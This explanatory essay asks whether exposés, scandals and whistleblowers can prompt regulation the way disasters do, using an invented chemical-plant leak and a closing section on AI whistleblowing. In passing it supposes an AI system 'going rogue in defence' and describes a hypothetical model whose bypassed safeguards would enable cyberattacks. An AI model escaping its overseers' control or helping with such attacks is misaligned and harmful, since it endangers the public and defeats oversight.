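# Exposés and scandals as substitutes for disaster in prompting regulation

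## How a scandal differs from a disaster

Governments often tighten safety law after a disaster. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska and spilled oil. The next year the US Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, ending a long deadlock over spills (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, *During Disaster*, 2021). Other safety laws followed a publication. Congress passed two food laws in 1906, a few months after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described Chicago's slaughterhouses, and later books, leaks and insiders' documents preceded rules on cars, pesticides, surveillance and online platforms. Scholars disagree about how much the publications contributed. The disagreement now matters in practice for artificial intelligence (AI), because lawmakers are weighing rules against some harms that have not happened yet.

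Political scientists treat the question of what prompts regulation as part of agenda setting, the process by which some problems get the attention of the public and of lawmakers. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, starts from the fact that governments face more problems than they have time or money for, so serious ones can go unaddressed. A disaster can move a problem up the agenda, but researchers disagree about what else can.

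### Exposés, scandals and disasters

An exposé is a publication that reveals conduct or conditions that were hidden or that the public had not noticed. *The Jungle* is one, although it is fiction. A muckraker is a journalist who investigates wrongdoing to bring about reform. President Theodore Roosevelt applied the word to American magazine writers in 1906, as a criticism. Ida Tarbell, who documented how the Standard Oil company crushed its competitors, is a standard example. A whistleblower, unlike a muckraker, is an insider who discloses wrongdoing or danger to an authority, the press or the public. Edward Snowden did this in 2013 when he gave journalists files on mass surveillance from the US National Security Agency, where he had worked as a contractor.

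*In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler 2026) defines a scandal by three features: a transgression of law or norms, its public revelation, and intensive media coverage driven by disapproval. Its example is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used a Facebook app to obtain the private information of as many as 87 million people. The firm's methods became front-page news in 2018. Most revelations never get that kind of coverage, sometimes only because there is too much other news that week. A single writer can produce an exposé, but it becomes a scandal only if other editors pick it up and many readers are angered by it.

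A disaster is a sudden event that causes visible deaths, injuries or destruction, such as the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Disasters and scandals often occur together, because accident investigators tend to find that somebody had ignored a warning. A warning that becomes public before the accident is the harder case, and the one that matters for preventive law.

### Three definitions of a focusing event

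A "focusing event" turns public and official attention to a problem and puts it on the policy agenda. The term can cover both disasters and scandals, though some definitions exclude scandals.

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, coined the term "focusing event" in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. According to Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*, Kingdon based the book on interviews with more than 240 people involved in policy-making, mainly in health and transport. Kingdon thought that statistics alone seldom get officials to act, and that problems "need a little push", which could come from a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, or a policy-maker's personal experience. One of his symbols was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of high-technology medicine. Later writers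 objected to the breadth of this definition, which would cover both a leaked memo and a senator's bad experience in hospital.

In *After Disaster*, a 1997 study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, Thomas Birkland narrowed the definition to something he could measure. An event qualifies if it is sudden and relatively uncommon, does harm or shows that greater harm could follow, concentrates its harms in one area or community of interest, and becomes known to policy-makers and the public at almost the same time. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) later argued for dropping symbols and personal experiences from the concept. He wrote that they have no definite time and place and that campaigners constantly make and spread symbols, whereas an event comes from outside and often dismays people who would have preferred to keep the matter quiet.

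Culpepper and colleagues offer what they call a friendly amendment, which keeps the idea of a sudden, rare occurrence but drops the requirements that its harms be concentrated and that everyone learn of it together. The 2008 financial crisis focused attention on financial regulation even though it hurt people almost everywhere and Goldman Sachs knew the market was sinking well before the public did. They argue that the event matters because it draws more people into the dispute and because elites have trouble controlling how the media frame it, both of which also happen in corporate scandals.

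Culpepper and colleagues' amended definition requires a focusing event to draw the public's attention and propel the issue on to the agenda. A scandal without these effects would not count, so the definition cannot be used to find out how often scandals have them. Birkland guarded against this problem by speaking of *potential* focusing events, whose force nobody can know until afterwards, and looking for their effects in the following two years. Scandals should likewise be classed as events that could move a problem up the agenda, and evidence is needed to establish how often they do.

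### An explosion and a leak

In one invented case, a tank at a chemical plant explodes, killing twelve workers and blowing out windows across the neighbouring town. In another, a clerk at a similar plant sends a newspaper six years of safety memos. The plant's engineers had warned every year that a relief valve was sticking and that a tank could burst, but the managers kept putting off the repair. Nothing at this plant has exploded. Birkland's criteria classify the two cases as follows.

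The explosion is clearly sudden. The leak half meets this criterion at best, because readers learn about the valve in one morning but it has been sticking for six years. Anyone who wants to delay action can point out that nothing changed overnight. Both events are uncommon, since chemical plants rarely blow up and their internal memos rarely reach the press.

The two cases seem to differ most in harm, but the leak still meets Birkland's definition because he also counts events that reveal the possibility of harm. Its claim is weaker, though, because the company can dispute a possibility but not twelve deaths. Its lawyers will say that worrying is part of an engineer's job and that the valve has held. The nuclear industry responded similarly after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, a partial meltdown that did no visible damage and, by all accounts, killed nobody.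 Its representatives readily testified before Congress and presented the accident as proof that their backup systems worked. Birkland found that oil companies behaved differently after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, when the evening news showed oiled birds. Their representatives testified less often than before the spill, and when they did testify, they preferred to talk about oil spills in general.

The explosion meets the test of concentration because it hits one workforce and one town. The leak also meets it, but only because a factory has a fixed location and the people living beside it know they are the ones affected. The 87 million Facebook users affected did not share a location, so a scandal about personal data would fail the test unless one stretched "community of interest" to cover everybody who uses a website.

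The last criterion, simultaneous knowledge, is the hardest for a leak to meet. Everyone learns of an explosion at once, whereas a leak can happen only if some people already knew. Whether the leak fails depends on Birkland's wording, which has changed. His 1997 definition concerns policy-makers and the public, so if no inspector had seen the memos, officials and townspeople would learn of them at the same time and the leak would pass. In 2019 he wrote of "elites" instead. If the plant's managers count as elites, as Goldman Sachs does for Culpepper and colleagues, every leak of this kind fails.

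Birkland stresses that nobody in a policy dispute can plan a focusing event and so gain an advantage from it, but several people can do this with a leak. The managers have had six years to prepare a defence. The clerk and the editor choose the day of publication, and they may choose the week in which a legislature takes up a bill on plant safety.

An event can miss some of Birkland's criteria and still take over the agenda. DeLeo and colleagues tested the COVID-19 pandemic against the same list and found that it was not sudden, at least for American officials, who had weeks of warning; that it was not confined to one area; and that officials knew of it before the public did. It met only the criteria of rarity and harm. Yet it had a larger effect than any other outbreak they studied, going back to 1995, on both entries in the *Congressional Record* and stories in *The New York Times*. A strict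 reading of Birkland therefore leaves out events that plainly took over the agenda, which supports the amendment. The pandemic is good evidence that an event can do this without being confined to one area or becoming known to officials and the public at the same time. But it killed people in enormous numbers, which a set of memos does not, so it is no evidence that an event can take over the agenda without visible harm.

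After an accident, the people responsible can often blame chance rather than human failing, as DeLeo and colleagues note, by insisting that nobody could have foreseen it. The leaked memos rule out that defence, because somebody did foresee the danger and put it in writing. Birkland observes that an event adds something to a debate only if it brings new knowledge about causes or remedies, and that many disasters bring little that experts did not already have. After an explosion, investigators still have to work out what went wrong, whereas the memos identify the valve from the start.

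### Three streams and a window

Attention alone does not produce a law. Kingdon's explanation of how attention turns into policy, now called the multiple streams framework, is one of the most widely used in the study of policy. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. Kingdon described three largely independent streams in government. The first carries problems, the conditions that compete for officials' attention. The second carries proposals, which specialists, civil servants and campaigners draft and redraft, often for years before anyone in power is interested. The third carries politics: who holds office, what organised interests want, and what politicians think the public mood is.

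Occasionally officials recognise a problem, a workable proposal is ready, and the political mood favours action, all at the same time. Kingdon called this short period a policy window. He used "policy entrepreneurs" for the people who spend their time and money waiting for one, ready to argue that their proposal is the answer to whatever has just gone wrong. In the invented town, the entrepreneur might be a union official who has taken a draft rule on valve inspections from office to office for ten years. After the explosion, she has perhaps a few months to get it adopted. Her opponents know this too, and Birkland describes their natural strategy as delaying until the alarm fades and people begin asking what the rule would cost.

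Even a real disaster does not open a window for new policy by itself. Signé, drawing on Birkland's work, says the outcome depends on whether the public was already interested in the subject, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to use the event. Kingdon wrote that focusing events need "accompaniment". This held even for an event as large as the attacks of September 11, 2001. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within weeks, but Birkland observes that many if not most of its provisions had been on the political right's wish list for years. The commission set up to find out how the attacks had succeeded did not exist until more than a year later. School shootings in the United States have repeatedly drawn public attention, and Congress has mostly responded with harsher penalties and money for school security, the measures it could most easily agree on.

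Later scholars split the window in two. In a version Signé describes, an "agenda window" opens when a problem is matched with a proposal, and a "decision window" opens when politicians can assemble the votes to adopt it. An event may open only the first, in which case a legislature holds hearings but passes no law.

In Kingdon's scheme, the clerk's memos mainly affect the problem stream, by turning a matter for plant engineers into a matter for the public. They may also alter the politics, if enough people are angry. They add little to the proposals beyond the hint that someone should fix the valve, so reform after a leak of documents depends on the union official and her ten-year-old draft at least as much as reform after an explosion does. Kingdon gave the press and public opinion a fairly modest role. *The Kingdon-Khan Model* (Khan, Smith and Meyer, 2025) proposes a fourth, "social" stream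 for the media, public opinion and social movements, which continuously shapes the other three. That revision matters more for scandals than for disasters, since a scandal exists only as long as people are reporting and condemning something.

### Why corporate scandals travel further than political ones

Research on political scandals partly supports the view that they change little. Culpepper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a link to a scandal cut the likelihood of a vote for a candidate by 12 to 26 percentage points when voters knew nothing about the candidate except party. When voters know a good deal more, the effect often falls to nothing. People judge transgressions by the other side's politicians more severely than those by their own, and left-wing and right-wing newspapers each favour scandals involving the other side. Partisanship even affects which misdeeds become scandals,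 because opponents find it easier to publicise an accusation against a politician who is already unpopular.

In a corporate scandal, political parties usually gain nothing by defending a company that has cheated its customers, so they all denounce it and promise to deal with it best. Culpepper and colleagues add that subjects such as banking or data protection are "hard" issues, technical ones on which most voters have no settled view and no clear signal from their party, so more minds are open to change. The story is also simple, with a villain who has broken a rule that nearly everyone accepts. But corporate scandals are harder to start, because they lack the opposition politicians who often launch political scandals and keep supplying them with material. Journalists have to guess what will shock the public, and only the more startling revelations are likely to become scandals.

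Grossmann (2026), in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, summarises the broader claim of Culpepper and Lee's book *Billionaire Backlash*: corporate scandals can often mobilise the public against big business even where politics is polarised. A review of the book in Prospect gives two American exceptions. On climate change, people hold their views so firmly that scandals no longer sway them. Americans also never agreed on how to interpret the 2022 fall of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Culpepper and colleagues allow for a further exception, companies whose chief executive is also a political figure. Corporate scandals therefore have this advantage on subjects that have not yet divided the parties, and can lose it once the parties take sides.

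If the valve at the second plant is not a partisan issue, the clerk's memos would give the public someone to blame, and no party would urge its supporters to ignore them. Unlike in a disaster, though, nobody would have died. Under what conditions can a revelation create the same opportunity for regulation as a disaster?

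## The view that exposure can do the work of a disaster

The substitution view is that exposure can bring about regulation without a disaster. Its supporters start from an argument that economists developed between the 1950s and the 1970s, that most voters know almost nothing about the rules governing industry and that industries profit from this ignorance. A disaster changes this for a while, because everybody hears about it without trying. Supporters think a good enough story in the press can do the same.

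### Rational ignorance and capture

The American economist Anthony Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, argued that it makes sense for most people to stay ignorant of politics. In his model, voters gather information only while it is worth the effort. Knowing which party to support benefits a voter only if her vote decides the election, since otherwise the same party wins anyway. If the better party would leave her $10,000 better off, and her chance of casting the deciding vote is one in ten million, finding out which party that is would be worth a tenth of a cent to her. Everyone might gain if the whole electorate studied policy, but no single voter can bring that about, and Downs saw no practical way for a government to force people to be well informed.

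Some people do have reason to study a policy. Most of us earn our income from one or two sources and spend it on many things, so we have far more at stake in the rules for our own industry than in the rules for any one product we buy. A chemical company will read every line of a bill on valve inspections, but its customers won't, because the bill might change what they pay by only a few cents. Downs therefore expected democratic governments to favour producers over consumers, even though consumers are more numerous. The people living beside the plant have more at stake than the customers, but however much they study, they can't learn that the valve is sticking if the memos are in the company's files.

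In 1971 another American economist, George Stigler, drew a harsher conclusion in *The theory of economic regulation*. He wrote that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated ...". One of his examples was the quota on imported oil, which raised what Americans paid for petroleum products by at least $5 billion a year. He was sure that informed voters would reject the quota if asked directly, but they instead elect a representative to vote on hundreds of matters. A representative who refuses favours to ten large industries makes determined enemies of them all, and the majority is not grateful enough to make up for it. According to ProMarket (2021), an online economics magazine, Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the point that a compact group of producers can organise more easily than a scattered public.

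Economists now call this regulatory capture, the tendency of regulation to serve the industry it is meant to restrain. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article. Much of his evidence concerned rules that kept out competitors, such as occupational licences and limits on the weight of trucks that competed with railways. It is weaker evidence about safety rules, which companies often resist. Another essay in ProMarket, published fifty years after the article, criticised Stigler for overclaiming in his most famous sentence. Stigler also thought that politicians can ignore a preference that many people hold weakly, but that they would ignore it less if citizens could get information more easily.

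### How the press makes information cheaper

Dyck, Moss and Zingales (2008), in *Media versus Special Interests*, argue that commercial media reduce both of the obstacles that keep voters ignorant. The first is the work of finding things out. Nobody will spend six months reading an industry's files to inform a single vote, but a magazine can pay a reporter to do it and spread the expense over all its readers. The second is the time it takes to read the results. Even a clear twenty-minute summary isn't worth the time for someone whose vote will almost certainly not matter, so the magazine has to make it enjoyable. Downs had already accepted that some people enjoy being informed for its own sake, and he counted whatever people pick up from a newspaper at the barber's as free. An exposé succeeds if it gets people to read about a subject like valve inspections for pleasure or to pass the time.

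People can learn a lot this way without meaning to. When former president Bill Clinton had heart surgery in 2004, the public followed the story because he was famous, and the coverage was full of information about heart disease. Bookings for heart examinations at one company's Chicago-area clinics rose sharply immediately afterwards.

Dyck and colleagues give a political example too. In July 2005 the Republican leader of the US Senate announced that the chamber would take up permanent repeal of the estate tax, a tax on large inheritances, as soon as it returned in September. Then Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. *The New York Times* published two and a half times as many articles about poverty in September as in August, and the repeal dropped off the agenda until the following June. Although Katrina was a disaster, a flood has no obvious bearing on inheritance tax. Dyck and colleagues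 think the senators held back because the coverage had shown voters how poor many people in New Orleans were. If they are right, a reporter's investigation of poverty might have had the same effect without a flood. One example can't establish that, but Dyck and colleagues also tested their argument on votes in Congress during the muckraking era and found an effect.

Dyck and colleagues use a simple model to explain why a newspaper might take the public's side against an industry. They line readers up from poorest to richest and assume that each wants news written from the standpoint of someone with her own income. They also assume that poorer readers are quicker to stop buying when the price rises or the paper's standpoint moves away from theirs. The most profitable standpoint is then the one that divides the readers' total price sensitivity in half. If the poorer half of readers accounted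 for 60 per cent of that sensitivity, spread evenly among them, the paper would do best to write for someone about 42 per cent of the way up the line. It can favour poorer readers because richer ones are less likely to leave. Consumers tend to be poorer than factory owners, so a profit-maximising paper will usually tell a story about pollution from the consumers' side.

The argument predicts that capture will depend on how good a story a subject makes. Few people will read about the economics of pension plans for pleasure, so the pension industry can expect to shape its own rules. Unsafe drinking water makes a much better story, and Hollywood made a successful film about it, *Erin Brockovich*. A bad pension rule could ruin more people than a polluted well and still get less coverage. Dyck and colleagues add in a footnote that a large enough scandal can make even a dull subject newsworthy,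 but their example, the spectacular collapse of a big pension plan "with a large number of financial casualties", is close to a disaster. Their theory therefore best supports the substitution view on subjects that already frighten or disgust people, while on dull subjects exposure may still work only after the damage is done.

They also expect the press to fail under certain conditions. An owner may prefer to protect their investments in a regulated industry, and an outlet that depends on a few large advertisers cannot easily offend them. The muckraking magazine *Everybody's* lost seven pages of advertising while it ran a series on the beef trust, the group of companies that dominated meatpacking. The advertisers who withdrew included a railway and sellers of ham, preserved meats, soap and fertiliser.

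### Latent opinion and the corporate villain

*Billionaire Backlash* (2026), by the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee, also starts from the assumption that business normally wins. While Dyck and colleagues concentrate on what voters do not know, Culpepper and Lee concentrate on what voters already think but rarely act on, which they call latent opinion, a term from the political scientist V. O. Key. Lee told Grossmann that politicians believe they understand the opinions that polls record and activists express, but worry about latent opinion because they cannot tell how much of it there is. Someone may have felt for years that chemical companies get away with too much but never voted on it because, as Culpepper told Kempf (2026) in *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy*, subjects such as immigration and tax rates crowd it out.

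Kempf asked whether a scandal changes these opinions or only activates them. Culpepper answered that it does a bit of both. People largely hold the views beforehand, but a scandal helps them connect complaints they could not have put into words. A review in the California Review of Books lists existing opinion as one of three things the theory requires, along with anger and information clear enough to show people that somebody is being harmed or taken advantage of. An exposé on a subject people have no feelings about should therefore fail.

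A scandal can also offset the influence of business because it makes people angry "all at once and altogether", Lee told Simon in *In wake of public outrage, professor sees hope for democracy*. If a hundred residents are each privately uneasy about the plant, the company can ignore them. Once they have all read the same memos, each knows that the others are angry, and so does the local congressman, who can respond to that anger without changing his own mind. According to Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026), Culpepper and Lee say that during the fight over the Dodd-Frank banking law in 2010, nobody in Congress changed their mind about the bill, but opposing it became politically riskier.

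People need someone to be angry at, and companies have few partisan defenders. Culpepper told Kempf that corporate scandals are among the few stories that left-wing and right-wing media still cover in much the same way. In their survey experiments, stories about particular families a company had hurt and plain accounts of what the company did mostly differed little in how much they stirred people, although Lee had expected the family stories to stir them more. This partly supports the substitution view, since an exposé can name a culprit even when it has no victims to show. But the plain accounts still described real corporate wrongdoing, and people may react differently to a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

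Culpepper and Lee expect policy entrepreneurs, rather than an angry public, to write the laws. These people may work inside government, like the former European competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager, or outside it, like Max Schrems. Schrems was an Austrian law student spending a semester in California when a talk by a Facebook lawyer made him realise how much the company knew about people, and he went on to fight the big technology companies in court for years. Culpepper says such people are all tenacious, but tenacity is not enough on its own. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse has given his speech on climate change in the US Senate about 300 times, but most Americans have already made up their minds on the subject. Culpepper and Lee therefore accept that somebody has to prepare a reform in advance. They disagree with the preparation view, that exposure only completes reforms already under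 way, because they think many prepared reforms would have died without the scandal.

Culpepper and Lee do not claim that scandals usually work. Lee told Grossmann that the average effect across all scandals might be small and perhaps not very positive. Their book is about what scandals can do, and its successful cases don't show how often to expect success. Culpepper also concedes that laws made in anger are often flawed. He thinks governments will almost inevitably over-regulate at such moments and then repeal the worst rules, which he finds acceptable because the richest interests get their way most of the time otherwise.

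Karpf, a media scholar who admired the book, doubts that the press can still fill its role. Billionaires now own many of the outlets that would have to report on billionaires, and he thinks the book's proposed remedies are halfhearted. Dyck and colleagues' theory raises the same concern, because it depends on media owners who want only profit.

Culpepper regards AI as a classic case of latent opinion. In April 2026 he told Grossmann that majorities on both left and right wanted regulation, but politicians held back because the economy depended on AI investment and they feared falling behind China. He expects heavy regulation once something goes wrong. The triggers he has in mind include a financial crash, an AI system going rogue in defence and an attack that shuts down hospitals, all of which would do their damage before anyone passed a law. So although he is a leading advocate of the view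 that scandals can prompt regulation, on AI he seems to be waiting for something much like a disaster.

### Warnings from inside AI companies

Advocates of AI whistleblowing think a warning could come earlier. Bullock and Arnold (2025) note in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that employees often see wrongdoing well before the public or the government does. They expect the gap to be especially wide in AI, where the people who built a model may be the only ones with the information and expertise to recognise its dangers. The AI publication Transformer adds, in *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, that some catastrophic risks could appear long before a model's release, while only the company is using it and outsiders have nothing to examine.

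Governments can also find out through measures such as audits and safety tests, but the United States required few of these when Bullock and Arnold wrote. They doubt that such measures would make insiders unnecessary. Even though securities trading is heavily regulated and fairly well understood, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has awarded more than $2.2 billion to whistleblowers since 2012.

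Bullock and Arnold imagine a company that trains the best model on the market. In a routine internal test, the company finds that a user who bypassed the model's safeguards could use it to plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Rivals are about to release their own models, so the company adds protections that its staff think anyone could defeat, misrepresents the test results in public and releases the model. Nobody has been hurt yet, and it is unclear whether the company has broken any law. If an employee reported the results to the government and the company fired her, she might have no legal protection. Existing whistleblower laws often cover only reports of lawbreaking, so Bullock and Arnold want them to cover reports of serious danger too, as they already do for US federal employees and railway workers.

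Their imaginary company resembles the chemical plant with the sticking valve, except that it has also lied, and the public can be angry about a lie without understanding cyberattacks. Without the lie, the employee could offer only a forecast, which others could dispute.

But the legal protection that Bullock and Arnold favour might not produce a scandal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that senators from both parties introduced in 2025, covers reports of "substantial and specific" dangers to public safety, public health or national security, but only if the employee makes them inside the company or to the appropriate officials. Bullock and Arnold say it would probably not cover disclosures to the media or fears about highly speculative future harms. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that a law protecting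 warnings about public health might not clearly extend to a newer worry, such as AI systems that are very good at persuading people.

A confidential report may be enough if an agency already has the power to act on it. If no rule covers the danger, someone must persuade legislators to write one, and Culpepper and Lee's argument implies that this will often take public anger. Transformer's writer, a journalist who worked on the Snowden documents, has found that whistleblowers usually approach the press only after official channels have failed them. Karl Koch, who founded the AI Whistleblowing Initiative to campaign for better channels, argues that good internal reporting catches small problems before they become crises. Such reporting would make AI safer, but it would also prevent some scandals that might have led to a law. Transformer recommends whistleblower protection to the industry as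 a possible way to avoid prescriptive regulation.

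## The view that exposure is not enough

Culpepper and Lee concede that somebody has to prepare a reform before a scandal breaks. On the preparation view, this concession undermines most of their case. If campaigners have already drafted a bill, and powerful firms and officials already want one, a revelation may determine when a law passes, but it has little effect on whether one passes or what it contains. The casualties view instead holds that a revelation is too easy to dispute, and that strong preventive rules usually require deaths or damage that nobody can deny.

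The two doubts lead to different advice. A campaigner who believes the first should draft a bill and find allies during the quiet years, then use whatever leak or explosion comes along. A campaigner who believes the second should expect a leak to fail however good the bill is.

### Who already wanted the law

In *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, Law and Libecap (2006) studied the Pure Food and Drugs Act, one of the two American food laws of 1906. They found that producers, consumer groups and officials manoeuvred to shape the law to their own benefit, and that the muckraking press influenced when it passed. Several of them wanted regulation for reasons that did not come from *The Jungle*. Makers of established foods wanted to hold back cheaper substitutes. Firms that sold nationwide wanted one federal law instead of dozens of state ones, and the director of a Chicago wholesaler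 complained to Congress that it took a lawyer in each state to know the rules. The federal Bureau of Chemistry stood to gain staff and powers.

The chemical industry around the invented town would probably be divided in similar ways. A rival company that had already replaced its valves would welcome a rule requiring everyone else to do the same, and would want it to specify the model it had bought. The clerk's memos might get a rule through the legislature, but the wording would come from the rival's lawyers or the union official's old draft.

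Legislators in a hurry tend to use what is available. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, the law professor Roberta Romano describes this pattern in American laws passed after financial crises, which adopt ready-made solutions that often fit the problem badly. Because her evidence concerns crashes, the preparation view does not favor disasters over scandals, and if the view is right, both have much less effect than people think.

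Even if an exposé affects only the timing of a law, it matters more the longer the law would otherwise have taken. Congress considered several food bills in the 1890s and early 1900s and passed none of them, because the interested parties kept blocking one another. By 1900, for example, no wording could satisfy both camps of baking powder manufacturers. Law and Libecap think such conflicts might have prevented any federal law, rather than just delaying it beyond 1906, if the muckrakers had not made opposition politically damaging and given scattered consumers a cause to unite around.

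A defender of the preparation view can reply that the parties would have agreed eventually. Settling this would require evidence of whether they were moving closer to agreement before the exposé appeared. The preparation view is more plausible where the industry itself wanted the law, as Kolko and Libecap argue the big meat packers wanted federal inspection.

### Deaths as proof

According to *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), scholars commonly hold that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. Its examples include *The Jungle*, Ralph Nader's report on car safety, and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people. People who hold the casualties view would not group the books with the gas leak.

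Until a death settles whether a danger is real, each side can bring its own experts. Physicians and scientists who testified to Congress around 1900 disagreed about whether the preservative borax or certain baking powders harmed people, and Law and Libecap found little evidence of widespread poisoning from processed food. An industry that wants no law needs only to keep such a dispute going. Congress legislated anyway in 1906, which is a difficulty for the view that casualties are needed, although reformers could at least prove that many sellers were lying about what was in the food.

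Unlike an explosion, an exposé also has an author, whom the company can dismiss, sue or otherwise attack. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 15 industries and the years from 1978 to 2020. Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation (the range allows for cases with missing information), between 43 and 57 per cent saw their career prospects suffer, and four received death threats. All 30 still got their information out, so the figures show the harm to whistleblowers rather than how often attacks on them discredit their disclosures. Such lists mostly omit people whom retaliation silenced.

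A scandal also needs a transgression, and the obvious response to a transgression is to punish whoever committed it, so an angry public may ask for punishment rather than new rules. The managers who ignored the valve memos could lose their jobs and the company could pay a large fine, and most people would then consider the affair closed, even though the law on valve inspections had not changed. Theranos, the blood-testing company whose founder went to prison for defrauding investors, raises the same worry.

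Existing law can turn a case about the risks of AI into one about fraud. Geoffrey Rapp, a law professor, told TechTarget in *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws* that an employee of an AI company might have federal protection for reporting that the company had lied to investors about the risks of its technology, but none for reporting the risks themselves. An employee with a good lawyer would therefore report the lie.

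Some of the best evidence for the casualties view comes from financial regulation. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, Coffee (2012) writes that commentators have noticed for years that securities reform seems to pass only after a stock market crash, a pattern that goes back to the South Sea Bubble of 1720. Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, agrees, and opens the article by claiming that legislators and regulators can overcome resistance "only after a catastrophic market collapse". Banks cannot deny that a crash happened, even if it killed nobody. Finance may be unusual, though, because it is the kind of dull subject on which Dyck and colleagues would expect the press to have little effect. The pattern may therefore not hold for food or cars.

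American drug law is a better test, because reformers tried exposure first. In the 1930s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) exhibited dangerous and deceptive products that were all legal under the 1906 law, and a reporter named the display "The American Chamber of Horrors". According to the FDA's *Part II 1938 Food Drug Cosmetic Act*, the bill to replace the old law still stalled in Congress for five years. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that 71 adults and 34 children died in the autumn of 1937 after taking a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the new law the following June.

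Supporters of the preparation view can also cite this case. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, writes that the opposing sides had resolved most of their arguments by 1937, and that the deaths "hastened" the law. But according to the FDA, the outcry also changed the bill's drug provisions, so the earlier drafts had not settled the law's content.

Neither these writers nor Birkland holds the casualties view in quite the general form given here. A leak only partly meets Birkland's definition of a focusing event, but he used that definition to choose which events to study and did not argue that scandals fail.

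### The issue-attention cycle

Even a scandal that nobody disputes has to hold the public's attention until a law passes. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that Americans rarely attend to any domestic problem for long, and called the pattern the "issue-attention cycle". It has five stages:

1. The problem exists, and may be at its worst, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
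2. Dramatic events, or something else, alarm the public, which is also enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly.
3. People gradually realise what a solution would cost, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit many of them. Drivers who dislike smog also like driving.
4. Interest declines. Some people are discouraged, others feel threatened or bored, and by then a newer issue is usually taking over.
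5. The problem settles into what Downs called "a twilight realm of lesser attention", with occasional revivals.

Downs thought that only some problems go through this cycle, and that those that do tend to share three traits. Most people do not suffer from the problem themselves, the suffering comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and the problem is not exciting, or no longer is. He observed that public interest in the troubles of American cities fell sharply once the riots were no longer on television every night.

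The sticking valve has all three traits to an extreme degree. Nobody has suffered from it yet, the company saves money by putting off the repair, and a valve gives television little to show. After an explosion there would be funerals, then an inquiry and a trial, and injured workers could still testify before the legislature a year later. A legislator who loses interest in the leaked memos, however, has little to remind her of them. Downs did not compare scandals with disasters, but this extension of his argument follows easily from his three traits.

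Attention to disasters fades as well. The political scientist Danny Hayes, quoted in Washington Monthly, considers coverage of natural disasters a particularly good example of the cycle of attention, because journalists move on unless new events keep drawing them back. New disclosures can draw them back even when nobody else has died. An editor with six years of memos can publish them a few at a time, and every company denial gives her a reason to print the next one.

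It matters more whether a government acts before the public starts to consider the cost. Peters and Hogwood point out in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) that Downs left this unclear. If the government acts early, the surge of interest produces agencies and programmes that do not disappear on their own when interest fades. Downs himself had noticed that some lasted, including the Office of Economic Opportunity, which outlived public interest in the War on Poverty.

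Peters and Hogwood tested the idea by coding 2,071 changes in the structure of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982, such as the creation, replacement or abolition of an agency. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, where they could compare activity before and after the peak, it averaged 66 per cent higher afterwards. They counted changes to organisations, which are a poor measure of how strict the rules were. Still, the result weakens the use of the cycle to argue that scandals are not enough, since a brief burst of attention may be enough if it lasts until the vote.

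People can also lose interest in a subject without changing their minds about it. Americans largely stopped naming pollution, Downs's own example, when pollsters asked about the "biggest" problems, but Resources for the Future's *Environment an Enduring Concern* found that support for environmental protection had lasted. In Culpepper and Lee's terms, the opinion had become latent again.

Even when exposure leads to a law, the law may not last. Coffee (2018) describes a "Regulatory Sine Curve", in which public anger after a crash produces dramatic reforms and the financial industry then wears them down, often until little remains. He wrote that by 2018 many of the reforms in the Dodd-Frank banking law had not been implemented or had been partly repealed. Romano believes nearly the opposite, that crisis laws are very hard to revise or repeal and so accumulate from one crisis to the next. Both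 could be partly right if a statute stays on the books while regulators delay or soften the detailed rules under it. If Coffee is right about laws that followed a market collapse, a law prompted by embarrassing memos would presumably be even easier to weaken.

### Whistleblowers where there are no rules

Poppy Alexander, a lawyer whose clients include the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, wrote in Bloomberg Tax's *AI Whistleblowers Can't Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* (2025) that American legislators were offering protection to AI whistleblowers instead of regulating the technology. She supports this protection, and had testified for a Colorado bill that would have provided it. But she thinks it is unfair, and possibly dangerous, to expect individual employees to hold back an industry into which investors have put more than $100 billion. She also wonders whether relying on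 whistleblowers reduces the pressure to regulate. She thinks an effective system would have both whistleblower protection and regulation.

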